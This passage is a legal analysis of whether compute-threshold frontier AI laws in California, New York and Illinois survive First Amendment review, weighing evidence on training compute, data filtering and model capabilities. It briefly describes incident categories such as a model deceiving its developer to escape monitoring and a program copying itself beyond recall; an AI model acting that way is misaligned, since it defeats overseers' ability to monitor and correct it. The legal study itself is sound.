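Only the weapons item depends mainly on what a model tells people. (Extortion works only if the victim understands the threat, but the First Amendment doesn't protect it.) The word "assistance" is broad enough to cover an agent that ordered the ingredients and ran the laboratory equipment. But if the legislature had been worried only about agents of that kind, it could have added weapons to the second item, which lists things a model does without human oversight. It listed weapons separately, without that limit, which suggests that it also wanted to cover a model that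 coaches a person.

The term "expert-level" makes the problem worse for the state because someone has to judge how good the model's help was, and for written help that means judging its content. SB 53's distinction between an expert's help and a beginner's resembles the distinction between specialized and general knowledge in *Humanitarian Law Project*, which helped persuade Roberts that the law in that case regulated speech because of its content.

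The definition then excludes risks from information that a model outputs if it is already "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. The legislature added this exclusion while narrowing the bill to meet opponents' concerns, and the exclusion follows the working group's advice about marginal risk. Like the similar exclusion in the FRONTIER Act, it helps the government argue that the law is well tailored because it narrows what the law covers.

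The exclusion helps a challenger mainly by implying that the definition covers information, since a legislature would otherwise have no reason to exempt some of it. This makes it difficult for California to claim that "assistance" means only physical or automated help. The exclusion also requires a much closer reading of the material than the sign rule in *City of Austin* did. Someone would have to read a protocol for growing a virus, find the closest match in a library, and decide whether the two were substantially similar.

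California could reasonably reply that the comparison is about causation, because an answer that anyone could have found in a library probably didn't make the attack possible. It could also reasonably say that the developer will usually make the comparison, when it assesses its own model. State officials might never read an answer unless something went badly wrong or they suspected the company of lying.

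The words "other than a foundation model" slightly weaken the first reply. If a rival's model has been giving out the same instructions for a year, they are already public in any ordinary sense and a second model adds little danger, but the exclusion doesn't apply. This is sensible, because otherwise the first careless developer would excuse all the others. Still, it is hard to explain by marginal risk alone why the law treats identical information differently depending on whether it came from a book or a model.

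The exclusion does not affect the compute threshold. A developer whose model could only give answers already found in a public library would still be a frontier developer and would still have to publish a report with the model's release. For the threshold, the definition is therefore only evidence of purpose, and a developer challenging the threshold has to rely on *Reed*'s second step. The duty to assess and describe catastrophic risk, however, refers to content in its text.

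Incident reporting is somewhere in between. One kind of critical safety incident is harm from a catastrophic risk, which includes harm from a weapon made with a model's help. Two others are theft of or tampering with a model's weights and loss of control of a model, if either leads to death or injury. The last is a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. A court could uphold most of these reporting requirements under intermediate scrutiny even if it had doubts about the one covering weapons.

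### New York's second version

New York's definition of catastrophic risk is the same as California's, including the exclusion for public information. New York also enacted ten findings, which are about as neutral as a legislature worried about AI could make them. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026) states that transparency can advance "accountability, competition, and public trust", that not all developers publish enough, and that incident reports let the government watch for new threats. None of the findings mentions a weapon, and only one is mainly about danger. It states that advanced systems "could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks" unless developers take care.

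A developer would point out that the bill defines "catastrophic risk" on the next page, starting with weapons. Most legislators probably understood the phrase that way, although strictly speaking the definition applies only to the new article that the bill adds to the business law, and the findings are not part of that article.

The first version of the RAISE Act would have been easier to challenge. It applied to developers that had spent over $100 million on training compute, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), and it used $10^{26}$ operations as its main cutoff for models. Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act to establish reporting requirements* (2025) quotes the bill's aim as protection from "automated crime, bioweapons and other widespread harm and destruction". The bill would also have barred developers from deploying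 a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

Hochul agreed to sign that version only if lawmakers amended it, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reprints part of her approval memo, which says that a new office will receive incident reports and "help facilitate transparency and safety". The legislature then repealed the new article and replaced it with one modeled on California's law.

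This is close to the re-enactment in wiser words that Warren predicted in *O'Brien*. New York kept its $10^{26}$ cutoff and enacted findings about transparency. There is no sign that anyone did this to prepare for a First Amendment suit. The legislature also changed more than its explanation, since the new version dropped the ban on risky deployments. A court would probably give the new findings more weight than descriptions of the old bill, but a judge looking for the legislature's actual motive might still doubt that its fear of bioweapons had disappeared in three months.

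The law exempts accredited New York colleges and universities when they do academic research on AI. The exemption favors some speakers over others, but it doesn't depend on the subject of their research, and none of these schools is likely to have $500 million models to protect from regulation.

### Illinois without findings

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has no findings between its title and its definitions, which repeat California's three dangers and the exclusion for public information. Another bill in the Illinois General Assembly included findings, one of which was that future AI might be used to create "novel threats to public safety", but they are weak evidence of why legislators voted for SB 315.

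The public statements at the signing were equally general. Pritzker called Illinois a "national leader in setting guardrails for responsible innovation and growth", according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026). The Daily Herald reported that the bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, compared AI to cars, electricity and air travel, which all brought risks that governments met with safeguards. He also said the harms were not theoretical. Neither man's remarks would help a developer challenging the law much, even if the court considered sponsors' remarks and signing statements.

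Without findings, developers have no enacted sentence about pathogens to quote, but Illinois also has none to quote about loss of control or transparency. The state would have to rely mainly on the law's structure to show that the legislature would have passed it for neutral reasons alone, as the government showed in *TikTok*. The structure helps, because two of the three dangers are mostly neutral and an independent auditor is as useful for checking a company's cybersecurity as for checking its tests of chemistry questions. A few careful findings might not have changed the result, since the definitions already matter more than anything else in the record.

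### No suit over a compute threshold so far

By early December 2026, apparently no one had brought a First Amendment suit against any of the three frontier laws, or a suit in any court about a compute threshold. Two of the laws haven't taken effect. The third, SB 53, requires things that the largest companies mostly did already. Anthropic supported it and told the legislature that the bill would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and other frontier companies followed. The business groups that wanted changes to the bill complained about trade secrets, penalties and the revenue test, and their letter, as the Assembly committee quotes it, doesn't mention free speech.

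The closest cases involve other kinds of AI law. In April 2026 xAI sued over a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, the company claimed that the law compelled speech, discriminated by content and viewpoint, and burdened users' speech. It also brought vagueness, interstate commerce and equal protection claims. But Colorado's law concerns how AI systems treat people, and xAI's challenge didn't have to rely on a neutrally worded numerical threshold.

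xAI had also sued in December 2025 to block AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to disclose information about their training data. That case was pending before the Ninth Circuit when Jenner & Block described it. Any ruling there would be more relevant to SB 53's publication duties than to its threshold.

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy, and the task force began work on January 9, 2026, according to BakerHostetler's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown*. The order named only one state law, Colorado's. It gave the Commerce Department until March 11 to identify "onerous" state laws for the task force, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

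The Justice Department joined xAI's Colorado case in April, apparently its first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026). It didn't say whether the task force was behind the move. The department based its challenge on equal protection, objecting that Colorado required companies to prevent unintended disparities by race and sex while allowing some discrimination meant to increase diversity. The three frontier laws have no comparable provisions, so the government would need a different argument against them. The task force has taken no known position on whether a compute threshold is content-neutral.

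## How well training compute tracks dangerous knowledge

If a developer sues over one of these laws, both sides will need expert witnesses on how closely training compute matches the danger the legislature had in mind. A cutoff that mostly covers harmless models and misses dangerous ones may fail the tailoring requirement. It may also make a judge suspect another purpose, much as Hialeah's rules on killing animals fit poorly with a concern about cruelty. But a very close match would also be a problem for the state. If every model above $10^{26}$ FLOP could produce instructions for growing a virus and no model below it could, a developer could call the threshold a proxy for those instructions, the kind of substitute Justice Sotomayor warned about in *City of Austin*.

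The state's case is strongest if training compute predicts a model's general capability well but its knowledge of any one subject poorly. The evidence seems to roughly fit this pattern, although compute now predicts general capability less well than it used to.

### Compute and benchmark scores

Language models' scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests, are closely related to their training compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, often has to estimate compute because developers publish too little to calculate it, and it sometimes bases the estimate on benchmark scores. The benchmarks it uses include MMLU, which has questions on 57 subjects, including law, history and virology. When Epoch tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is fairly good for models whose compute differed by a factor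 of about 50.

DeepSeek-V2 was an exception even in that check. It took about $10^{24}$ FLOP to train but scored like a model trained with 4.6 times as much. Epoch also left older, less efficient models out of its calculations and didn't use the method for "reasoning" models, which do a lot of extra computation while they answer.

### How many models are above the cutoffs

Epoch has identified 33 public models trained with at least $10^{25}$ FLOP, the cutoff in the European Union's AI Act. It estimates that only two of them exceeded $10^{26}$: xAI's Grok-3, at $4.6 \times 10^{26}$, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at $1.5 \times 10^{26}$, a figure Epoch labels speculative. The list ends in mid-2025, and Epoch couldn't rule out that another 22 models met the lower cutoff.

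The best figure for the end of 2026 is a projection from Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), which gives a median of about 30 notable models above $10^{26}$ FLOP by the start of 2027, with roughly 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. The projected median passes 200 by the start of 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) separately forecasts 81 models above $10^{26}$ FLOP and 165 above $10^{25}$ by the end of 2028.

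As more models cross a fixed compute threshold, the state can more easily answer the comparison with Minnesota's tax on a few large newspapers, but the threshold becomes a worse guide to danger. According to Epoch, the compute used in the largest training runs has been growing by a factor of about 4.6 a year, or nearly a hundredfold in three years. If that continues, a threshold that covered two models in mid-2025 will soon cover many that are far behind the leading ones.

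### What developers find when they test for danger

High scores on general benchmarks don't prove that a model is dangerous. System cards, the reports on capabilities and safety that companies publish with new models, provide more direct evidence.

Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 uses two levels of chemical and biological risk. A CB-1 model can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known type of weapon. A CB-2 model can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new type. Anthropic treats Opus 5 as CB-1 but not CB-2, and acknowledges that it is hard to be sure whether a model has reached even CB-1. In June, the company judged that Claude Sonnet 5, which is less capable than Claude Mythos 5, would give only limited help to people who couldn't otherwise make such weapons.

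Biological risk therefore seems to rise with general capability. But a state that relied on these findings would be relying largely on communicative harm, because the harm would come from what a model can teach an undergraduate.

The findings on cyberattacks are more useful to a state. Anthropic didn't train Opus 5 specifically for cyber tasks and thinks that any skill it has at them probably comes from general improvement. If that is right, a developer can produce a model good at breaking into computers just by improving its general capability, and a legislature has a sensible reason to regulate by that capability. Still, general capability tracks cyber skill only loosely. Opus 5 equals or beats Mythos 5 on many general tests but is substantially worse at exploiting software flaws.

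In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rated GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI defines a model at that level as one that can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a goal. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only the "High" level. Neither ability requires a user to learn anything, so a state could cite this evidence and keep its reason for regulating content-neutral.

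These results link danger more directly to capability than to compute. To defend a cutoff of $10^{26}$ in particular, a state would want to know how much compute each of these models took to train, and to show that the danger begins near that number.

A developer's safeguards also affect what people can learn from a model, and training compute doesn't measure them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products built on the same model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while organizations have to apply for access to Mythos. A compute threshold treats the two alike, although most users can get only the one with stronger safeguards.

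### Removing biology from the training data

Safeguards of that kind leave the knowledge in the model and try to stop people from getting it out. A developer can also try to keep the model from learning it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several language models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens, which takes about $2.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. One model was trained on unfiltered text. For others, the researchers first removed documents that contained two or more terms from a list related to biological threats. In some versions, a second program then checked the flagged documents during the last phase of training and put the harmless ones back. The stricter filter, which skipped this check, removed 8 to 10 percent of documents. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation used in training.

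The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about facts related to biological weapons but harmless in themselves. The test is easy to game, since always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and made a second version in which a model rates each answer separately. On the second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects didn't fall noticeably. The filtered models also withstood 10,000 steps of further training on biological text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards could.

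This is the clearest evidence that compute doesn't determine dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered and unfiltered models the same design and the same number of training tokens, so both would fall on the same side of any compute threshold. But the experiment was small. They stopped training once the unfiltered model got half the questions right, and their models were weaker than other open models of that size. A filtered model could also still use biological information given to it, for example through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with such a tool could look the information up directly, so the model would add less danger.

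Two studies from 2026 suggest that filtering training data works better on larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. They used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, because models of that size aren't good enough to show dangerous capabilities, and compared filtering out individual tokens with filtering out whole documents. With token filtering, their largest model was only as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the equivalent was about 1/30 of the compute. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss on other subjects.

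The other study, published in October, is about models that read protein sequences instead of English. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, and filtered viral proteins out of the training data for some of them. One test was to predict how a mutation would affect a protein. On nonviral proteins, the largest models improved on the smallest by the same amount with or without the filter. On viral proteins, the improvement was only 36 percent as large with the filter as without it. Most of that difference came from a single family of viruses, and the filter's effect didn't hold up well against further training.

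Both studies weaken the idea that a bigger model always has more knowledge of every subject. If a developer filters a subject out of the training data, more compute can improve the model in nearly every other subject while leaving it much weaker in that one. However, the filtered models were all trained with far less than $10^{26}$ FLOP, so a court would have to extrapolate a long way to apply these results to models of that scale.

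### Biological models far below the cutoff

Governor Newsom warned in his veto message that small, specialized models might be as dangerous as large ones. Biology is the obvious place to look for them. Evo 2, a model from the Arc Institute and its partners, learned from DNA instead of sentences and can propose new DNA sequences. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, estimate the training compute of their model and several others:

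| Model | Trained on | Training compute (FLOP) | Fraction of $10^{26}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| xTrimo | Biological sequences | $6.0 \times 10^{23}$ | 1/167 |
| ESM 3 | Proteins | $1.07 \times 10^{24}$ | 1/93 |
| Evo 2 | DNA | $2.25 \times 10^{24}$ | 1/44 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | General text | $3.28 \times 10^{24}$ | 1/30 |
| Llama 3.1 | General text | $3.64 \times 10^{25}$ | 1/3 |

All three biological models were trained with far less than $10^{26}$ FLOP, though each exceeds the $10^{23}$ cutoff that Biden's order set for biology. Epoch searched for biological models trained with at least $10^{25}$ FLOP and found none.

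Evo 2 shows how little compute a leading biological model needs, but it is a poor example of a dangerous model. Its developers excluded from its training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants. In tests, the model was bad at predicting such sequences, and when the team tried to make it produce proteins from human viruses, the results were essentially random. The team warned that further training might undo this protection. Anyone can download the model, and Arc Institute's *Evo 2* reports more than 100,000 downloads on one popular site.

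A legislature worried about dangerous biology would learn more from a list of a model's training data than from the amount of compute used to train it. A law requiring that list would fit the danger better, but it would also have to name a subject, such as biology.

### Getting more from less training

The relationship between compute and general capability is changing too. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes better algorithms as the most widely discussed threat to rules based on compute, because developers keep finding ways to reach a given capability with fewer operations. Distillation, which trains a small model on a large one's answers, can give the small model much of the large one's ability with a fraction of the compute. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used in the original training, so it can add a new skill without moving a model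 much closer to the cutoff.

The best-known case is DeepSeek, which built its reasoning model R1 on DeepSeek-V3, a model trained with about one-thirtieth of $10^{26}$ FLOP. Epoch AI (2026) cites R1 as an example of Chinese models with downloadable weights closing in on American models released only months earlier. The business groups that objected to California's revenue test had DeepSeek in mind, but the company poses just as much of a problem for the compute threshold.

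R1 also benefits from computation at the time of use, which doesn't count as training compute. As a reasoning model, it works through a problem at length before it answers. Evo 2 benefits similarly. When its developers wanted DNA with a particular physical property, they had the model generate many short pieces, used other programs to score them, and kept the best. Generating more pieces improved the final design without further training.

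*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) concludes that extra computation at the time of use threatens the whole strategy of regulating by training compute, since it could lift a model from below a cutoff to the level of models above it. However, a model as weak as GPT-4 might not be able to make good use of 100,000 times as much computation. A legislature could also count operations at the time of use, and the count would still be content-neutral. But coverage would then depend on how each customer ran the model, so a developer couldn't work out before training whether the law applied.

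### Two views from 2024

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the best-known case for these laws. They defended compute as a first filter, not as an accurate measure of risk. They also discussed separate cutoffs for particular fields, regular updates, and "effective compute", which adjusts the number of operations for improvements in algorithms.

The same year, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk was "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and that fixed thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

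Hooker was right about the rapid change. Reasoning models, which drove much of the progress in 2025, get part of their ability from operations that a training threshold doesn't count. It is too early to say whether thresholds will fail, as she predicted, because the first state law has been in force for less than a year. Heim and Koessler's argument has held up best for cyberattacks, where the most capable models from OpenAI and Anthropic have also been the most dangerous.

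A first filter can include some harmless models, since later tests will clear them, but it shouldn't miss many dangerous ones, because nobody tests the models it misses. The updates that legislators have planned mainly address the easier problem of including too many harmless models. Under the FRONTIER Act, for instance, an official could raise the threshold, which would exempt more harmless models but wouldn't catch a small, dangerous biological model. California's yearly recommendations could go further because they may include criteria based on capabilities.

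Effective compute would account for better algorithms, but it might make the threshold depend on content. To decide that one operation today is worth two from last year, a regulator has to compare models on some test. A broad mix of tests would raise little suspicion, but if the regulator chose a virology exam, the adjusted number would measure knowledge of virology. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) calls compute thresholds simple and clean but imprecise, and some of that imprecision helps a state that has to prove neutrality.

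### A large model without the biology

Suppose a company trains a language model with one trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, which takes $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. The company removes text about dangerous biology before training, and the model does no better than chance in tests on the subject. The law still covers the model. Even if filtering removed 9 percent of the tokens and the company didn't replace them, training would take about $1.09 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP.

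If the state justifies the law only by the danger of pathogen instructions, the company can argue that the law burdens a model that doesn't pose that danger. The state can reply that O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering on models trained with about 5,000 times less compute, and that somebody might train the knowledge back in. Both replies are reasonable, but a court that accepted them would be allowing the burden because a safeguard might not work. The state has an easier answer if it is worried about agents that break into networks, because removing virology papers doesn't make a model worse at writing code.

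The company's evidence also helps the state, because if the law still covers a model after every dangerous fact about biology has been removed, the threshold is not a very good proxy for those facts. The company would answer that *Reed*'s second step concerns the state's justification, which can refer to content even when the law fits its purpose poorly. The legislature could improve the fit by exempting models trained on filtered data, but it would then have to specify which subjects developers must filter out.

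### A small model with it

Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 10 billion parameters on five trillion tokens of DNA and includes the viral genomes that Evo 2's developers left out. Training takes $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, less than 1/300 of the cutoff. The state laws probably wouldn't cover the model even if it were larger, since a model trained only on DNA may not count as a foundation model.

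A developer of large language models would ask why a state worried about pathogens left out a specialized tool for designing sequences. The state could cite *TikTok*, which allows a government to address one part of a problem at a time. It could also say that it was worried about chatbots that coach amateurs, not about specialized design tools. The second answer explains the gap well, but it amounts to saying that the law is about what chatbots tell people.

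Lowering the general cutoff to $10^{23}$ would cover the DNA model. But Epoch counted at least 324 models likely to be above that line by May 2025, and many of them would have no special ability in biology. A lower cutoff for biological models alone, like the one in Biden's order, would fit the danger much better but would arguably be content-based on its face. A state concerned about cyberattacks by autonomous agents wouldn't need either change, because a model that only produces DNA sequences can't break into a computer network.

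## A compute threshold statute argued both ways

Suppose a state passes a law stricter than any of the three frontier laws, with this operative sentence:

> No person may release a model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations until the Office of AI Safety has reviewed it and found that it poses no unreasonable risk of mass harm.

The law defines mass harm as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It doesn't mention weapons, biology or any other subject. "Release" covers both publishing a model's weights and letting customers use the model online.

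The legislature could have enacted this text with any of four records:

| Record | What the findings cover | Likelier classification | Deciding precedent | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen | Large models can explain to amateurs how to make a pathogen | Content-based | *Reed* | Fairly high |
| Agent | Agents built on large models can break into networks by themselves | Content-neutral | *Corley* | Moderate |
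| Combined | Both dangers, plus loss of control | Content-neutral, except for tests of virology | *TikTok* | Low |
| Silent | Nothing | Content-neutral, at least at first | *O'Brien* | Moderate |

The last three columns are predictions. A court could also classify the threshold separately from the review. The threshold determines which models need a review, and the review determines which of those models the public may use.

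### Findings about pathogen knowledge

With the pathogen record, the developer can argue that the legislature enacted only one reason for the threshold, which is the information people can get from models. On this argument, the reason fails the basement test from *Eichman* because nobody could use a model's answers to grow a virus without understanding them.

The developer can also argue that the review makes the statute content-based. To find out whether a model could coach an amateur, someone in the office has to ask it about viruses and judge the answers, and the company may release the model only if the answers are useless. In *Humanitarian Law Project*, Chief Justice Roberts similarly called a law content-based because whether the plaintiffs could speak depended on what they said.

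The state would reply that preventing an epidemic isn't an "impermissible" purpose under *City of Austin*. It could also cite the Ninth Circuit's *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a challenge to California's reporting requirements for social media companies. The court said in a footnote citing *O'Brien* that whether officials had meant to chill speech played no role in its analysis. But X Corp. had relied on legislative history and statements by the state's attorney general, so the footnote doesn't require courts to ignore reasons written into a statute.

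The Supreme Court also recently supported *Reed*'s second step in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), where Justice Thomas repeated for six Justices that a law can regulate the content of protected speech either "on its face" or in its justification. The pathogen record therefore probably makes the law content-based. The main doubt is that the Court has not yet applied the second step to a law whose text is as neutral as a threshold number of operations.

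### Age checks and partly protected speech

*Paxton* also gives the state its best argument for intermediate scrutiny despite the reference to content. Texas requires a commercial website to verify that its visitors are adults if more than a third of what it publishes is sexual material harmful to minors. Thomas agreed that the law targets such material because of what it communicates, but he applied only intermediate scrutiny.

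Thomas reasoned that a state's power to keep this material from children includes the power to require proof of age. In his view, adults have a right to see the material but not to avoid proving their age, so the burden on them is incidental, like the burden on protesters in the draft card case. He also added a word to the phrase from *Ward*, writing that Texas could justify its law without reference to the "[protected]" content of the speech.

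A state could try to rely on that bracketed word. The First Amendment doesn't protect someone who knowingly helps a murderer plan a crime. The state could argue that the legislature is concerned with unprotected instructions to would-be killers, and that the burden on students and scientists is incidental.

The argument probably goes too far. Thomas relied on the long history of obscenity law and age checks in shops, and pathogen instructions have no comparable history. He also agreed with the dissent that, for fully protected speech, a burden gets the same scrutiny as a ban. An ACLU attorney who represented the losing challengers argues in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), an article in the Cato Institute's annual review of the Court, that the new rules cover only material "harmful to minors". The attorney has reason to read the decision narrowly, but the opinion supports that reading.

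The Texas law also lets an adult see everything by showing a driver's license, whereas under the compute statute a virologist can do nothing to get access to a model the office has refused to approve. A law requiring developers to check a user's credentials before a model answers detailed questions about pathogens would be a closer match. But its text would single out a subject, so the state could defend it only by persuading a court that the answers are at least partly unprotected.

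### Findings about agents that attack networks

With the agent record, the developer would first point out that an agent breaks into a network by writing. The *Corley* court itself accepted that computer code can be speech. The developer would add that the law keeps the whole model off the market, including its answers about history or cooking, because of one capability.

The state would rely on *Corley* to answer that it cares only about what the commands do to computers. The office could put an agent in a mock network and record which machines it got into, without judging the text it wrote. The size of the burden matters when a court later asks whether the law restricts too much speech, but it doesn't make the state's reason refer to content.

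The state should win this argument, though *Corley* binds few courts and the Supreme Court has never adopted its reasoning. The state can also cite the agent findings as a reason for treating large models differently, which helps it answer the comparison with Minnesota's ink tax.

Small changes in drafting could weaken the state's position. For example, if the findings also said that large models teach inexperienced hackers, one of the legislature's reasons for the law would depend on what people learn from the models.

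### Findings about both dangers and loss of control

On the combined record, a judge following *TikTok* would ask whether the legislature would have passed the same law without the pathogen findings.

The developer would say no, because a ban on release is so drastic that legislators would accept it only to prevent a pandemic. It could add that the definition of mass harm starts with deaths, and most cyberattacks kill nobody. The state could reply that the definition also covers $1 billion in damage, which is easier to imagine from an attack on banks or a power grid than from a failed attempt to grow a virus. Loss of control also explains why the review has to come before release, because a state can fine a company after an ordinary accident but may not be able to recall a program that has copied itself to other computers.

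The state's argument is somewhat better for the threshold and for the general duty to submit to a review. It doesn't work for tests of whether a model can explain virology, since only the pathogen findings support those. A court might apply strict scrutiny to the virology tests and intermediate scrutiny to the rest. It would then have to decide whether the rest could stand alone, which depends on state law. The Ninth Circuit left that question to the trial court in *X Corp.*

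This result is the least certain of the four because the Supreme Court set no standard for mixed justifications, and a judge who preferred Justice O'Connor's approach in *Turner* would apply strict scrutiny.

### No findings

If the legislature enacted no findings, the developer would have to look for the legislature's reasons in hearings and speeches. xAI tried something similar in its suit over AB 2013, California's training data law. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes how the company cited a passage in a state senate analysis to argue that the law was really aimed at bias in AI. Judge Jesus Bernal rejected the argument because the passage came from a supporter's testimony, not from a legislator or the statute.

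The state would also cite *O'Brien* and, in the Eleventh Circuit, *Hubbard*, and it would probably win at first. But it would soon have to identify the interest the law serves, because even intermediate scrutiny requires the government to do so. If the attorney general tells the judge that the law prevents engineered pandemics, the state will have supplied the reason the legislature left out.

The office will also have to explain its decisions. Suppose it refuses to approve a model and tells the company in a letter that the model gave accurate answers about growing anthrax. The company could use that letter to argue that the law is content-based as applied to its model, and the letter would be better evidence than any speech by a sponsor. So the state's position is strongest before the office has refused to approve any model.

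### When review becomes a prior restraint

Regardless of the record, the law forbids a company to release a model even though no one has found anything wrong with it. Releasing a model may count as speech, though this is less certain for its weights than for an online service. If it does, the law is a prior restraint, which courts presume to be unconstitutional.

The test for a permit system depends partly on whether the system is content-neutral. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a film censorship board, the Supreme Court held that a censor must decide quickly and go to court itself to justify a ban. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court didn't require those safeguards for permits for park events of more than 50 people, because that system was content-neutral. Chicago still needed standards clear enough to limit officials' discretion, and applicants had to be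 able to appeal to a court.

The developer could therefore demand the *Freedman* safeguards on the pathogen record, while the state would need only to satisfy the Chicago test on the agent record. The model statute is weak under both standards because it sets no deadline and "unreasonable risk" is vague enough that an official who disliked a company's politics could delay its model for months. A legislature could fix most of this with a 30-day limit, published tests and a quick appeal. It could avoid the problem altogether by letting companies release models without permission and penalizing them if they were careless.

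### Reporting to the state

Suppose the legislature removes the ban, so that a developer may release any model it likes but must send the office a report within 30 days of training one above the threshold. The statute then imposes no prior restraint, because nobody needs permission, but the required report raises a new problem of compelled speech.

The main precedent is the Supreme Court's *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*, 2018). California required licensed clinics that mainly served pregnant women to post a notice about the state's free and low-cost services, including abortion. Many of these clinics existed to discourage abortion. Unlicensed centers had to post a notice saying they had no license. Justice Thomas, writing for five Justices, held that the licensed clinics' notice was content-based because it forced them to deliver a particular message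 and so changed the content of what they said.

This reasoning makes the four records much less important. A reporting requirement refers to content because it tells the company what to write about, and careful findings about agents don't change that. The more important question is whether the report fits an exception to strict scrutiny.

Compelled commercial speech usually gets intermediate scrutiny. An easier test for a law to pass comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) and covers "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a service. The Court upheld a rule for lawyers who advertised that clients would pay no fee unless they won. Their ads had to say that clients might still owe some costs. In *NIFLA*, Thomas found that this test did not apply, because abortion is a controversial topic and the clinics' notice described the state's services instead of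 the clinics' own.

The result for AI developers depends on what the report has to contain. A duty to report the number of operations, the dates of the training run and the measures that protect the weights from theft would probably survive, because these are facts about the company's product. But a duty to estimate how likely the model is to help someone make a pathogen would require the company to state a judgment.

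The California law at issue in *X Corp.* covered social media companies with at least $100 million in annual revenue. Twice a year, each had to tell the attorney general whether and how it defined hate speech, disinformation, extremism and several other categories, and how often it acted on posts in each category. The state called this a transparency measure, but the Ninth Circuit said the relevant question was "transparency into what?" It held that the reports weren't commercial speech, because they revealed a company's opinions on intensely debated subjects. California argued that companies only had to report policies they already had, but the judges didn't think that changed the nature of the speech. The court did not decide whether the state could require companies to report their terms of service and how they enforced them, without naming any category of content.

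A law requiring developers to estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe could easily face strict scrutiny, even if the estimate went only to the government. A state would argue that the subject is uncontroversial because nobody debates whether engineered pandemics are bad. But courts have found controversy outside politics too. Sokhansanj and Arnold point out that judges have struck down cancer warnings about acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk, and experts disagree at least as much about the risk of an AI catastrophe. The Ninth Circuit also blocked a law that made online services report on the risks their products posed to children.

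### Publishing a safety framework

Now suppose that the company must publish a safety framework instead. This duty may be easier to defend in one respect than a duty to file a confidential report, although it sounds heavier. According to the part of the order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, Judge Bernal decided that California's training data law probably compelled only commercial speech, because it gave the public information for choosing between competing AI models. Customers can't use a confidential report to make that choice.

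In March 2026, Bernal refused to block the law, but the ruling was a limited victory for California. He applied intermediate scrutiny instead of the *Zauderer* test and thought it was too early to tell whether the law required more than necessary. He warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits". xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit.

A framework also contains more opinion than a list of data sources. The legislature could require a company to publish whatever safety policy it follows, or to say that it has none. That would be fairly close to the terms-of-service requirement, on which the Ninth Circuit didn't rule. It could instead require the company to explain how it judges the risk that its model will give expert help with weapons, which would make the company discuss its product in the government's terms. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts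 instead of judgments and to avoid making businesses adopt the government's framing of a contested issue.

California has already moved a little in this direction. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the law requires less in reports and frameworks than the vetoed bill did and drops a requirement to disclose testing. It still requires large developers to address catastrophic risk, so the duty to publish a framework is probably more vulnerable than the duty to report a stolen model.

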